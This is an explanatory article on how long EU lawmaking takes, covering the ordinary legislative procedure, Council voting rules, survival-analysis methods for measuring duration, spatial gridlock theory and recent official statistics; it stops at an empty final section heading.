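# How long the European Union and other international organizations take to decide

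## How the EU makes laws and how researchers time them

The European Union (EU) has 27 member states, and its institutions pass laws that bind all of them. A law begins as a proposal from the European Commission. It takes effect only after ministers from the member states, and in most cases a directly elected parliament, have agreed on its text. Since the 1980s, political scientists have timed individual proposals to find out what makes the process fast or slow. They usually measure legislative duration, the time from the Commission's formal proposal to the adoption or signing of the law.

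### The three institutions

The Commission, the EU's executive, has one member from each member state. With few exceptions, only the Commission may propose a law. It can withdraw a proposal, but it must give reasons.

The Council of the EU consists of national ministers, a different set for each subject. Much of its work happens below the ministers. More than 150 working parties and committees of national officials examine proposals first, and the member states' ambassadors, who meet in a committee called Coreper, take up whatever the officials could not settle. Member states take turns holding the Council presidency for six months each. The presidency chairs the meetings at all three levels and negotiates with Parliament for the Council.

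The European Parliament has 720 elected members. For each proposal, one of its committees appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's report and guides the proposal through to the end of the procedure. The other political groups may name shadow rapporteurs to follow the proposal for them.

The EU makes three kinds of binding law. A regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive sets goals that each state must meet through its own laws. A decision binds only those it is addressed to.

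### One proposal, from the Commission to the signature

Most EU laws now go through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text. The Commission sends its proposal to both of them and to the national parliaments, which have eight weeks to object that the matter does not belong at EU level. Except in urgent cases, Parliament's committee cannot take its final vote until those eight weeks are over, according to the European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020). This sets a short minimum time for passing non-urgent laws.

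In the committee, the rapporteur drafts amendments, other members add theirs, and the political groups bargain over compromises before the vote. Meanwhile, the Council's working party goes through the same proposal. Formally, Parliament acts first by adopting a position. If the Council approves it, the directive becomes law. Otherwise, the Council sends back its own position and a second reading begins.

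In practice, Parliament and the Council seldom wait for each other's formal position. Once the parliamentary committee has adopted its report, it can decide to open negotiations, though the full Parliament (the plenary) can contest that decision. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then hold informal meetings called trilogues. They work from a four-column table, with one column for each institution's text and a fourth for the compromise. Del Monte's *Understanding trilogue* (2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. Of the 415 proposals in that count, 118 needed no trilogue, so the others averaged about three meetings each.

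A trilogue deal is provisional. Parliament's committee votes on it, and lawyer-linguists from both institutions check the text in every official language, which usually takes eight weeks. Then the plenary votes, followed by the ministers in the Council, who often vote without discussion because Coreper has already settled the matter. Parliament's President and a representative of the Council presidency sign the act. It appears in the EU's *Official Journal* and, unless the legislators have agreed otherwise, enters into force on the twentieth day after publication.

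According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the first reading has no time limit, while at second reading Parliament and the Council each have three months, which they can extend by one. If they still disagree, a conciliation committee has six to eight weeks to find a joint text. Hardly any proposals now get that far. Del Monte reports that in 2019–2024 Parliament and the Council settled 86% of laws at first reading and the other 14% at early second reading, which means that negotiators reached a deal before the Council had adopted its formal first-reading position. Practically all the bargaining therefore takes place during the first reading, when no deadline applies.

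### Voting rules and the other procedures

The treaty article behind a proposal determines how many governments must agree. The default is qualified majority voting, which requires support from at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) that together hold at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council of the EU uses this rule for about 80% of its legislative work, according to its *How does the Council vote?* Unanimity is still required for subjects that governments regard as sensitive, such as indirect taxation, foreign policy and the EU's long-term budget. Any state can veto a decision on these subjects, but an abstention does not block it.

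The threshold for a qualified majority has changed over time, so in a study that spans decades the term covers several slightly different requirements. Until November 2014, each state had a number of votes that depended roughly on its size. In the years that the early duration studies cover, a proposal needed about five-sevenths of the total, according to *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub 1999), a study of EU directives from 1974 to 1995.

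Parliament's power also varies by procedure. Under the consultation procedure, once the most common, the Council decides after Parliament gives a non-binding opinion. The Council must wait for that opinion, so Parliament can delay a proposal but not block it. The cooperation procedure, which no longer exists, gave Parliament a second reading. If Parliament rejected the Council's text, or amended it with the Commission's support, the Council could override Parliament only by a unanimous vote. The ordinary legislative procedure gives Parliament an absolute veto.

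Three treaties produced this arrangement. In 1987 the Single European Act extended qualified majority voting to more policy areas and created the cooperation procedure. In 1993 the Maastricht Treaty introduced co-decision, the first version of today's ordinary procedure, for a limited number of areas. In 2009 the Lisbon Treaty made co-decision the general rule and renamed it the ordinary legislative procedure. The first two reforms each changed the Council's voting rule and Parliament's power together, and nearly every proposal under cooperation or co-decision also came under majority voting. Researchers therefore have to use statistical methods to separate the effects of the two changes on speed.

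### Where the clock starts and stops

Nearly all duration studies measure time from the Commission's formal proposal. König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, considers this shared design a major advantage of the field because it lets readers compare studies.

Researchers stop timing at different points. Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, stop at the Council's decision, and Golub stops at adoption. Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi (2025), in *Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union*, stops when Parliament and the Council sign, which leaves out acts that Parliament does not sign. Stopping at the trilogue deal would usually give a figure at least eight weeks shorter than any of these, because the language check comes afterwards. None of these measures includes the Commission's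 drafting beforehand or the time states then need to write a directive into national law.

The studies differ more in which proposals they sample than in how they measure duration. Golub collected 1,262 proposals for directives. He left out regulations because many are routine, such as yearly updates of farm prices, and he had no reliable way to separate these from the important ones. Schulz and König included all three binding instruments, 5,183 proposals from 1984 to 1994, and objected that directives make up less than a fifth of EU legislation. Both choices are defensible, but the typical duration in one sample can't be used to check the other because the two studies address different questions.

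### Forward lag and backward lag

Even when researchers use the same sample and the same start and end points, they can track speed over the years in two ways. Golub distinguishes forward lag, which groups proposals by the year the Commission made them, from backward lag, which groups them by the year of adoption. The two lags are the same for any single proposal but can move in opposite directions for groups, as with these seven invented proposals in a data set that ends in January 2007.

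| Proposal | Proposed | Adopted | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2001 | January 2002 | 12 |
| B | January 2001 | January 2005 | 48 |
| C | January 2001 | January 2005 | 48 |
| D | January 2001 | January 2005 | 48 |
| E | January 2004 | January 2005 | 12 |
| F | January 2004 | July 2005 | 18 |
| G | January 2004 | still pending | more than 36 |

By year of proposal, the median lag falls from 48 months for 2001 to 18 months for 2004. (The middle of the three values for 2004 is 18 no matter when G passes.) By year of adoption, the median rises from 12 months for 2002 to 48 months for 2005.

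Both series are correct. In 2005 the Council dealt with three old proposals, whose age raised the backward lag, while new proposals were moving faster than before. Someone who saw only the backward series would wrongly conclude that the EU had slowed down. For this reason, Golub treats a sudden jump in backward lag as a sign that ministers are resolving long-standing disagreements. Conversely, backward lag makes the Council look fast if it passes only easy new proposals and lets the hard ones pile up.

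### Proposals that are still pending

Proposal G is censored, meaning that it is still undecided when data collection ends. In January 2007, researchers know only that it will take more than 36 months.

Dropping G makes delay seem to have fallen sharply, because the remaining 2004 proposals average 15 months, against 39 months for those of 2001. But if G eventually passes in January 2012, after 96 months, the true average for 2004 is 42 months, slightly worse than for 2001. Entering G at 36 months, its age when the data end, gives an average of 22 months, which is still far too low. The error is largest for the most recent years, because their slow proposals have had the least time to finish.

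Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi, whose data contain only concluded proposals, sorts them by year of signature to avoid a false drop at the end of the series. But this produces a backward lag, which has the same weakness as the 2005 figure above.

Of the 5,183 proposals in Schulz and König, 28% had no Council decision by the end of 1995. Some of those had probably been abandoned. Ministers can shelve a proposal by doing nothing, as Schulz and König note, so a very old pending proposal may amount to a rejection. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal, as it had done with 121 of Golub's 1,262 by the end of 1996. His statistical models use 1,141 cases, exactly the number left, so his estimates of delay seem to cover only proposals that passed or still could.

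Missing information about the early stages of a proposal also causes difficulty. The database that Schulz and König used was complete only from 1984. They excluded Council decisions on older proposals because no statistical method could satisfactorily correct for the missing information.

### Survival functions and hazard rates

Survival analysis, a set of methods familiar from medicine and engineering, deals with censoring by using each case for as long as it is under observation. It rests on two quantities. Write T for the time a proposal takes. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T exceeds t, or in plain terms the share of proposals still undecided at age t. The hazard rate h(t) is the rate of adoption at age t among proposals still pending at that age:

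h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

where S′(t) is the slope of the survival function.

At 12 months, all seven invented proposals are pending and the Council adopts two, a rate of 2/7, so 5/7 remain undecided. At 18 months, it adopts one of the remaining five, a rate of 1/5, so 4/7 remain undecided. Proposal G counts as pending both times and leaves the calculation at 36 months. Excluding G from the start would have made the rates 2/6 and 1/4, both too high.

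This treatment is fair only if researchers stop observing a case for reasons unrelated to its prospects. That is true when data collection ends, but not when a hopeless proposal is withdrawn.

To estimate the effect of voting rules or anything else, researchers often assume a definite shape for the curve. Both early studies chose the log-logistic:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (at)^b)

h(t) = b·a^b·t^(b−1) / (1 + (at)^b)

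Here a and b are positive numbers. The value of a determines how quickly proposals pass, with half adopted by t = 1/a. The value of b determines how the adoption rate changes over time. The rate falls from the beginning if b is 1 or less, but rises to a peak and then declines if b is greater than 1. For example, if a = 1/12 per month and b = 2, half of the proposals pass within a year. The adoption rate is about 4% a month at three months, 8% at twelve months, and 4% again at four years, when one proposal in seventeen is still pending.

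There are good reasons to expect a proposal's chances of passing to rise and then fall. A new proposal cannot pass at once, because national parliaments have eight weeks to examine it, working parties must meet and Parliament must form a view. Its chances improve as these steps are completed. They later decline because, according to Golub, proposals that have not passed by then become permanently deadlocked. Sorting produces the same pattern even if no single proposal's chances change, because the easy proposals pass first and those that remain are increasingly the hard ones.

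Golub had no strong theory about what shape the curve should take, so he fitted three different curves. They were nearly indistinguishable, and his main estimates barely depended on which one he used. However, the published parameters suggest that the shape varies with the sample. On the usual convention, Golub's scale parameter of 0.597 implies a b of about 1.7, which means the adoption rate rises and then falls. Schulz and König report −0.106 for the constant in b. This is presumably the logarithm of b, since b must be positive. That would make b about 0.9 and the adoption rate highest at the start, which is plausible because more than two-thirds of the proposals in their sample concern farming and trade, and many of these are quick adjustments to existing law.

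### The Cox model

The Cox model avoids the choice of a curve. It has the form

h(t) = h₀(t)·e^(βx)

where x might be 1 for a proposal under majority voting and 0 for one under unanimity, and h₀(t) is a baseline rate of any shape. Each time the Council adopts a proposal, the method compares that proposal with all the others still pending at the same age. The baseline is common to all of them and cancels out, so the analyst can estimate β without knowing it.

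The model relies on the proportional hazards assumption, which says that the ratio between the two groups' adoption rates, e^β, is the same at every age. If majority voting doubles the adoption rate in the second month, it must also double it in the fiftieth.

Schulz and König found that proposals under majority voting had a much higher adoption rate than those under unanimity during the first 300 days, but that the rates were about equal after that. A formal test that let the effects vary with time supported this finding, so they rejected the Cox model, which assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio between the two groups' rates stays constant. The log-logistic model suits this pattern better because its rates for two groups converge as proposals age. Golub also rejected proportional hazards in 1999 after running diagnostics, but he later used Cox models for a larger set of 1,669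 directives.

That change started a long dispute. Golub (2007) argued in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* that all four earlier survival studies of EU decisions had methodological problems serious enough to make their conclusions unreliable. König replied that Golub's re-analysis had reversed the direction of three effects, and that repeatedly changing statistical methods could not replace measuring what governments wanted. An analyst can still use a Cox model that fails a proportionality test by letting the coefficient β change with a proposal's age. But a single Cox coefficient for the effect of voting rules is suspect without that adjustment.

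The rules can also change while a proposal is pending. A proposal from 1985 might start under unanimity and consultation but be subject to majority voting and cooperation two years later. In his 1999 study, Golub treated pending proposals as censored when the next treaty came into force, so those from before the Single European Act count as undecided on 15 June 1987, whatever happened to them afterwards. This avoids attributing the effects of the new rules to the old ones, but it discards the later history of the slowest proposals, which matter most to a study of delay. The alternative is to split each proposal's record at the date of the change and let x take a new value from then on.

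### Reading a coefficient

The log-logistic results usually come from an equation for the logarithm of duration:

ln T = β₀ + βx + error

A change in x from 0 to 1 adds β to the logarithm, so it multiplies the duration itself by e^β. The percentage change is

(e^β − 1)·100

A coefficient of 0.5 means 65% more time, and one of −0.5 means 39% less. Golub's coefficient of −1.36 for majority voting in the 1970s means 74% less time. The coefficient is close to the percentage change only when it is small (0.05 means 5.1% more time).

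When two effects apply to the same proposal, their coefficients must be added before being converted to a percentage. For example, coefficients of −1.0 and 0.6 sum to −0.4, or 33% less time. Converted separately, they are a 63% decrease and an 82% increase, and adding those percentages would wrongly give a 19% increase.

The direction of the comparison also matters. Schulz and König attach their coefficients to the rate a, so a positive coefficient means a faster decision. Their coefficient of 1.574 for majority voting means that a proposal takes 4.8 times as long under unanimity, an increase of 383%, or equivalently that majority voting cuts the time by 79%.

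Golub's coefficient of 0.903 means that the cooperation procedure lengthened the lag by 147%, to about two and a half times its former length. This is a 59% fall in decision-making speed, not the 147% fall that Golub reports, since speed cannot fall by more than 100%.

Coefficients from a Cox model describe the adoption rate, so a positive coefficient means faster adoption, and e^β is a ratio of rates. Doubling the adoption rate does not generally halve the waiting time, because the time saved depends on the baseline curve, which the Cox model does not specify.

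## Why more vetoes and wider disagreement should cause delay

The statistical methods above can show that one group of proposals takes longer than another, but not why. Most duration studies explain the difference with the spatial model of voting, which treats policies as points on a line. For a law on factory emissions, the left end might stand for no limit and the right end for a very strict one. Each government has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and prefers policies closer to that point. The status quo is the policy already in force.

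### The gridlock interval

Schulz and König illustrate the model with seven governments at points 1 to 7. Under unanimity, a status quo anywhere from 1 to 7 cannot change, because the government at 1 rejects any move to the right and the government at 7 rejects any move to the left.

Now suppose that five of the seven votes are enough. If the status quo is at 2.5, the governments at 3 to 7 all gain from a small move to the right, and they have the five votes they need. If it is at 3.5, only four governments want to move right and only three want to move left, so nothing happens. The same is true everywhere from 3 to 5, a range called the gridlock interval. The governments at its two ends are pivotal, because a move to the right needs the vote of the government at 3 and a move to the left needs the vote of the government at 5. In general, if n governments line up from left to right and a proposal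 needs k votes, the pivotal governments are number n − k + 1 and number k.

The interval also grows when preferences spread out. If every gap between neighboring positions increases by half, the interval's width rises from 6 to 9 under unanimity and from 2 to 3 under the five-vote rule. But Schulz and König note that more disagreement widens the interval only if the pivotal governments move apart. If the government at 7 moves to 12, the interval runs from 1 to 12 under unanimity but remains 3 to 5 under the five-vote rule. One extreme government should therefore delay unanimous decisions much more than majority decisions.

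Parliament makes no difference to the interval if its median member sits between the pivotal governments. Schulz and König expect it to sit outside, because Parliament has consistently wanted more European integration than any government. With Parliament at 9, their formulas give these results:

| Council rule | Parliament's power | Gridlock interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Non-binding opinion | 1 to 7 | 6 |
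| Five of seven | Non-binding opinion | 3 to 5 | 2 |
| Five of seven | Veto that a unanimous Council can override (cooperation) | 3 to 7 | 4 |
| Five of seven | Absolute veto (co-decision) | 3 to 9 | 6 |

In this example, Parliament's absolute veto cancels the whole gain from majority voting. With Parliament at 8, some of the gain would remain, and with Parliament at 10, the interval would be wider than under unanimity. So the model alone does not predict whether treaty reforms that changed both rules together would speed up or slow down lawmaking.

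Schulz and König did not measure governments' ideal points. They assumed that governments agree more about the internal market, agriculture, competition and trade, where the shared benefits of EU law are clearest, than about social policy, research or the environment. They also expected harder bargaining over directives, because some governments lack the votes at home to change national law.

The assumption about agriculture is doubtful. König later distinguished proposals that ministers had discussed in the Council from those they had approved without discussion. Almost half of the contested proposals concerned agriculture, partly because there were so many farm proposals. But his figures for regulations from July 1987 to October 1993 imply that ministers discussed about 23% of those on agriculture and 11% of the rest. If farm laws pass quickly, shared preferences are probably not the main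 reason.

### From gridlock to delay

The model so far doesn't involve time. Schulz and König add it by considering a status quo just inside the gridlock interval, say at 3.1. Four governments want to move right and need one more vote. Their proposal fails in the model, but in practice they have a reason to win over the government at 3 with a side payment, a concession on another law or a promise of future support. Such deals can get the proposal passed, but they take time to negotiate. When governments broadly agree from the start, they don't need to bargain for a missing vote. Schulz and König therefore assume that a wider gridlock interval means slower decisions.

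They call this a conjecture and say that few dynamic models yield testable predictions about duration. Häge (2012), in *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, objects that the spatial model allows no delay, because every government in it knows what the others want and policy changes either instantly or not at all. König concedes that predicting time requires further assumptions.

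The conjecture is plausible, but a wide interval could also make proposals fail instead of delaying them. The other governments will abandon a proposal if they would lose more by winning the last vote than they would gain from the new policy. Hertz and Leuffen (2009), in *Gridlock after Enlargement?*, used closely related theories to predict how many laws the EU passes, not how long each one takes. A study that timed only adopted laws would miss the proposals that failed because of disagreement.

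The width of the interval is also a crude measure of difficulty, because it is the same wherever the status quo lies. An alternative measure is the size of the winset, the range of policies that a sufficient majority prefers to the status quo. Under the five-vote rule, a status quo at 0 can be replaced by anything between 0 and 6, because the government at 3 accepts any policy less than 3 points from its ideal. A status quo at 2 can be replaced only by policies between 2 and 4. The gridlock interval is 3 to 5 in both cases, but the negotiators have much less room in the second. *The core or the winset?* (Drüner, Klüver and colleagues, 2018) compared the two measures and found that the winset had a strong influence, with decisions taking longer when it was smaller. This supports the general link between disagreement and delay, but not the measure that Schulz and König proposed.

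### The norm of consensus

On a rival view, the formal voting rule matters little because ministers avoid outvoting one another. In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew French officials from Council meetings, arguably to resist a planned extension of majority voting. The boycott ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg Compromise, an informal agreement that governments would try to find a solution acceptable to all of them when very important interests were at stake. France wanted such talks to continue until everyone agreed, and the six governments noted in the text that they differed over what to do if the talks failed.

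Many scholars believe that a broader norm grew out of this agreement, in which ministers who already have enough votes keep negotiating until the last opponents agree, even if no vital interest is at stake. *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek 2024) explains this view and then disputes it. If this norm held, the gridlock interval in the seven-government example would be 1 to 7 under either rule, and majority voting would save no time.

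Each year, 75% to 85% of the Council's legislative decisions pass without a negative vote or an abstention, according to LSE's *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union* (2013). These records seem to support the view above, but one would also expect unanimous votes if the formal rule worked well. The governments at 1 and 2 know that the other five can go ahead without them, so they may accept a small concession early and vote yes. Golub calls this influence the shadow of the vote. Novak (2014), in *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union*, attributes part of the apparent consensus to governments that hide a defeat to avoid blame for it.

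Golub and Ovádek compare the threat of a vote to nuclear deterrence because it can work without being carried out. The number of votes held therefore doesn't measure its effect. The early counts are also unreliable. A former Belgian ambassador put the number of majority decisions at six to ten for 1966–1974 and about 35 for 1974–1979, but Commission reports described majority voting as standard practice by 1977.

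Durations are a better test. If the norm governs behavior, proposals under majority voting should take as long as similar proposals under unanimity. If the shadow of the vote matters, those under majority voting should pass faster, even in years with hardly any recorded votes. The proposals compared must be similar because the treaties reserve unanimity for sensitive subjects, and proposals on easier subjects might pass faster under any rule. Golub considered a related objection, that only trivial matters came under majority voting before 1987. He replied that critics of the Luxembourg Compromise had themselves complained of deadlock over important proposals. His reply exposes an inconsistency in the conventional account, but it does not show that proposals under the two rules were equally difficult.

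The norm could also be partial or temporary. Golub accepts that majority decisions might have been even faster without the Luxembourg Compromise, and he suggests that a new "veto culture" may have emerged after 1993. If decision speed differed between the two rules, that would therefore be evidence against a norm that makes voting rules irrelevant, but not against a weaker one.

### Why more members might slow decisions

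Häge prefers an explanation based on transaction costs, the time and effort needed to reach an agreement. Unlike the spatial model, this explanation directly addresses how long decisions take. Governments do not know exactly what the others will accept, so they have to sound out positions, assemble a majority and draft compromises. This takes longer when more governments must approve. A high voting threshold also makes a government less afraid of being outvoted, and so less willing to compromise.

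In *Too Big to Run?*, Hertz and Leuffen (2011) apply the same reasoning to enlargement. Six governments form 15 pairs, 12 form 66 and 27 form 351. The number of possible disagreements therefore grows much faster than the number of governments, although ministers do not hold separate talks with every colleague.

Voting power theory gives another reason to expect delay. It measures the share of all possible coalitions that have enough votes to win. Seven governments with one vote each can form 128 coalitions, including the empty one, and 29 of these (23%) contain at least five members. With 14 governments and a threshold of ten, the required fraction is the same, but only 9% of coalitions can win. If each government votes yes or no at random, a larger group is more likely to split nearly evenly and fall short of a five-sevenths majority.

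Golub reports that in the actual Council the share fell from nearly 22% before 1973 to under 10% after Spain and Portugal joined in 1986. Hertz and Leuffen cite a forecast by the economists Baldwin and Widgrén that the share would fall from 7.8% with 15 members to 2.8% with 25 if the voting rules stayed the same.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often real proposals succeed, because governments do not vote at random and the Commission can choose proposals that it expects to pass. By the end of 1996 the Council had adopted 80% of the proposals in Golub's sample. A small share of winning coalitions also does not imply a long wait, since, as Häge points out, the theory does not indicate how long any particular coalition takes to form.

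### Whether new members widen disagreement

In the spatial model, the effect of enlargement depends on who joins. Suppose two governments join the original seven and proposals now need seven of nine votes, the smallest number that meets the five-sevenths threshold. If both newcomers are at 4, the gridlock interval remains 3 to 5. If they are at 8 and 9, it widens to 3 to 7. König therefore argues that enlargement should slow decisions only if it increases conflict among the members.

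Golub originally predicted that enlargement would slow both majority and unanimous decisions. When his data showed no such effect for the entry of Greece, Spain and Portugal, he suggested that newcomers already share many of the members' preferences, because a state must declare its support for existing EU law and show that it can adapt to it before joining. He offered this explanation after seeing the results, so they cannot count as a test of it. But it yielded a new prediction, that the accession of Austria, Finland and Sweden in 1995 would cause less delay than expected, if any.

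Hertz and Leuffen argue the opposite, that every enlargement has made the membership more diverse, whether by adding poorer states such as Greece, Spain and Portugal or states with high regulatory standards such as Sweden and Finland. Their simulation drew governments' preferred policies from a bell curve on a scale from 0 to 100, drew the status quo and the proposal at random, and counted how often the proposal passed. With a standard deviation of 35, about 10% of proposals passed under unanimity with six members, and 2% with 27. Growth from 15 to 25 members lowered the share that passed by at most 3 percentage points when the standard deviation stayed at 15, and by about 8 points when it also rose to 20.

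Even with a constant standard deviation, more random draws produce more extreme governments. The simulation therefore assumes what Golub disputes, because a state that must adapt before joining is not a random draw. The simulation's results also concern how often proposals pass, not how long they take.

### Predictions about duration

Researchers can check the following predictions against recorded durations:

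- Proposals under majority voting pass faster than those under unanimity. If a strong norm of consensus governs the Council, there should be no difference between similar proposals.
- Proposals take longer as Parliament's power grows from an opinion to a second reading to a veto. In the spatial model, this happens only if Parliament's position lies outside the Council's gridlock interval. Extra readings and negotiations could add time wherever Parliament stands.
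- Proposals take longer when governments' positions are farther apart. Under majority voting, the distance between the pivotal governments should matter more than the distance between the extremes.
- Enlargement slows decisions. If transaction costs are the reason, any increase in membership should have this effect, but if the spatial model is right, only new members that widen disagreement should.
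- Laws on the internal market, agriculture, competition and trade pass faster than other laws, and directives take longer than regulations and decisions.

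## What official records show about the length of EU lawmaking

EU databases give the date of each Commission proposal and each adoption, so researchers can measure how long laws take. In recent years, laws that needed Parliament's approval have taken about 20 months on average from proposal to signature. In earlier decades, the typical time ranged from under four months to more than three years, depending on the year and the kind of law.

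### From 1974 to 1995

Golub found that the adoption of directives sped up in the 1970s, which writers on European integration often describe as a time of paralysis. The median time to adoption fell from 1,177 days for directives that the Commission proposed in 1974 to 236 days for those it proposed in 1978, while the Council kept adopting about forty a year. Delays grew again from 1979. The median rose slightly between 1987 and 1991 and then steeply, and by 1994 decisions were almost as slow as they had ever been. The real increase was larger, because 135 proposals were still pending when Golub stopped counting.

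Binding proposals as a whole moved much faster. Schulz and König found a median of 156 days for 1984–1994. For regulations and decisions, the adoption rate peaked after 45 days. A few proposals took far longer, including a 1984 proposal on exemptions from value added tax that was pending for 3,626 days, almost ten years.

The Council took a year or more to decide 14.5% of the proposals it had decided by the end of 1995. That percentage excludes pending proposals, all of which were at least a year old by then. With those included, 39% of all proposals were still undecided after a year.

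Schulz and König also found a slowdown. The median time to a decision in their sample was around 110 days for proposals from 1984 to 1988, 144 days for those from 1989 and 392 days for those from 1993. Directives make up less than a fifth of the sample, so the slowdown of the early 1990s probably extended beyond the directives that Golub studied.

### Since 1999

*In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026) reports a mean of 639 days, or 21 months, for co-decided laws between July 1999 and August 2024. The mean excludes laws that only codify or repeal existing legislation or adapt it to institutional changes, because such laws pass quickly by design.

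Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi found a similar figure, a mean of 586 days for 968 laws. The data come from 1,154 Council decisions between 2010 and 2021, 91% of them under the ordinary legislative procedure. There are fewer laws than decisions partly because a proposal that goes to a second reading can produce more than one Council decision.

The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* also counts from proposal to signature. It reports a mean of 20 months for the 415 laws of the 2019–2024 term, or 24 months excluding those that went through the urgent procedure.

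First readings of non-urgent laws seem to have become about two months slower. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (the ordinary legislative procedure) gives a mean of 17 months for all laws agreed at first reading in 2019–2024, against 18 months in the previous term. But the 17-month mean includes dozens of urgent laws, and without them it was 20 months. Parliament had hardly used the urgent procedure before 2019, so urgent laws probably had little effect on the earlier mean.

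### Differences by reading, instrument and subject

Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi's data give these means for different groups of laws:

| Group | Mean duration in days |
|---|---|
| Agreed at first reading (820 laws) | 502 |
| Agreed at second reading (142 laws) | 1,055 |
| Agreed at third reading (6 laws) | 880 |
| Directives | 759 |
| Regulations | 555 |
| Decisions | 351 |
| No other EU body gave an opinion | 440 |
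| One other body | 518 |
| Two other bodies | 772 |
| Three other bodies | 766 |
| Four other bodies | 993 |

Laws that went to a second reading took twice as long as those that did not, but the extra reading may not explain the whole difference, since negotiators are more likely to need one when they disagree. The timing of elections also matters. Laws agreed at early second reading in 2019–2024 took 39 months on average, and nearly all were spending programs for the EU's long-term budget. The previous Parliament had adopted its position on these programs before the 2019 election, and the new Parliament had to finish the negotiations.

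First-reading averages are also hard to compare over long periods. According to the European Parliament, the share of laws agreed at first reading rose from 28% in 1999–2004 to 72% in 2004–2009 and 85% in 2009–2014. Many difficult proposals that would once have gone to a second or third reading are now agreed at first reading, which raises the average even if no proposal takes longer than before.

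The figures for the three instruments fit the prediction that directives take longer. Directives also met more opposition, with at least one government voting against or abstaining on 44% of them, compared with 31% of regulations and 22% of decisions.

The prediction that laws on the EU's core economic subjects pass faster has less support. The mean was 607 days for internal market laws and 551 for agriculture, both close to the overall mean of 586. Among subjects with at least 50 laws, justice and home affairs took longest, at 724 days. These differences don't correspond closely to open opposition in the Council. At least one government withheld its support from 56% of environmental laws but only 16% of financial ones, yet the two groups took almost the same time, 603 and 587 days. These are raw averages, so a subject with many directives will look slow for that reason alone.

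The last rows of the table concern opinions from bodies such as the European Central Bank and the Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups. Only the increases from no body to one and from one to two were statistically significant. Waiting for an opinion can take time, but broad proposals also attract more opinions and would probably take longer anyway.

### Whether lawmaking has slowed down

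The median of 156 days for 1984–1994 and the mean of 586 days for 2010–2021 do not show that EU lawmaking now takes almost four times as long.

One reason is that a mean is much higher than a median when a few proposals take very long. On a log-logistic curve with b greater than 1, the ratio between them is

mean / median = (π/b) / sin(π/b)

For the earlier example curve, with b = 2 and a median of 12 months, the mean is about 19 months. If b is 1 or less, as in Schulz and König's estimate, the mean is infinite, so a sample average would keep growing as researchers waited for the slowest proposals to pass. Schulz and König chose the median because so many of their proposals were pending, but the infinite mean is another good reason to use it.

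The two samples also contain different kinds of law. The proposals in Schulz and König's sample were mostly about agriculture and trade, and only 7% came under procedures that gave Parliament a formal role. All 968 of the later laws needed Parliament's signature. A sample with the same mix as the first would probably have a much lower average duration today.

Comparisons within a single data set are more reliable. Golub found that the median duration rose sharply in the early 1990s, as did Schulz and König, whereas Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi found no clear trend from 2010 to 2021, apart from a lower median in 2020. None of these data sets runs from the 1980s to the present, so none can show how much durations changed over that whole period. Lawmaking was not always faster in the past. The median directive from 1974 took 1,177 days, compared with a mean of 759 days for directives in 2010–2021.

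Even within one parliamentary term, the average depends on the date of the calculation. A mid-term report by the European Parliament gave a mean of 12 months for laws concluded at first reading by the end of 2021. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Co-decision procedure* (2024) put the mean at 15 months four and a half years into the term, and it ended at 17. Parliament's counts imply that the first-reading laws concluded after 2021 took about 20 months on average. The early figure was low partly because it included urgent pandemic laws and excluded slower proposals that had not yet finished.

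Any average for the term that began in July 2024 would also leave out the present Commission's slowest proposals, which will take years to become law. This Commission took office in December 2024, so none of its proposals that are already law can have taken much more than two years. It has announced over 400 legislative and non-legislative initiatives, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

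### What the slowest laws mean for planning

An average of 20 months is a poor basis for a deadline. In the data of Bressanelli and colleagues, 10% of adopted laws took more than three years. For the same period, they counted 2,201 proposals that were adopted and 260 that were withdrawn or rejected, so about 11% of proposals with a final outcome failed. These figures suggest that of every 100 proposals that reach an outcome, about 80 become law within three years, 9 become law later and 11 fail.

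The forecast also changes as a proposal ages. On the example curve, half of the proposals still pending after two years need at least 12 more months, and half of those still pending after four years need at least 21 more. A long wait therefore doesn't mean that a decision is near. Other log-logistic curves give different numbers, but the remaining wait eventually lengthens on all of them.

A proposal can stall even after negotiators agree on it. The Commission proposed new rules on coordinating national social security systems in 2016. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached provisional agreements in March 2019 and December 2021, but the member states' ambassadors rejected both. In 2024 the proposal carried over to the next Parliament as unfinished business. Other proposals move forward after years without progress. The Council blocked the directive on women on company boards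 for ten years before negotiators agreed on it in June 2022.

### Comparison with national parliaments

*Gridlock Dynamics in the EU Decision-Making Process* (Garcia Perez de Leon, 2014) compared how long the EU and five of its member states took to pass laws. The mean was 442 days for 1,400 EU acts passed between 2002 and 2008. For 1982–2002, it was 75 days in France and Ireland, where parliaments have weak powers to review bills, and 105 days in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, where those powers are stronger. On these figures, the EU took four to six times as long.

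The ratio is uncertain because the periods barely overlap, and Garcia Perez de Leon gives no source for the national figures and does not explain which bills they cover. The bargaining also happens at different stages. A national government usually settles disputes among its ministers and coalition partners before it sends a bill to parliament, where it can often count on a majority. The Commission has no such majority, and the governments that must agree do much of their bargaining after the Commission makes its proposal. The comparison is good evidence that EU proposals wait longer than national bills once they are public, but weak evidence about the total time from an idea to a law.

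### Time before the proposal and after adoption

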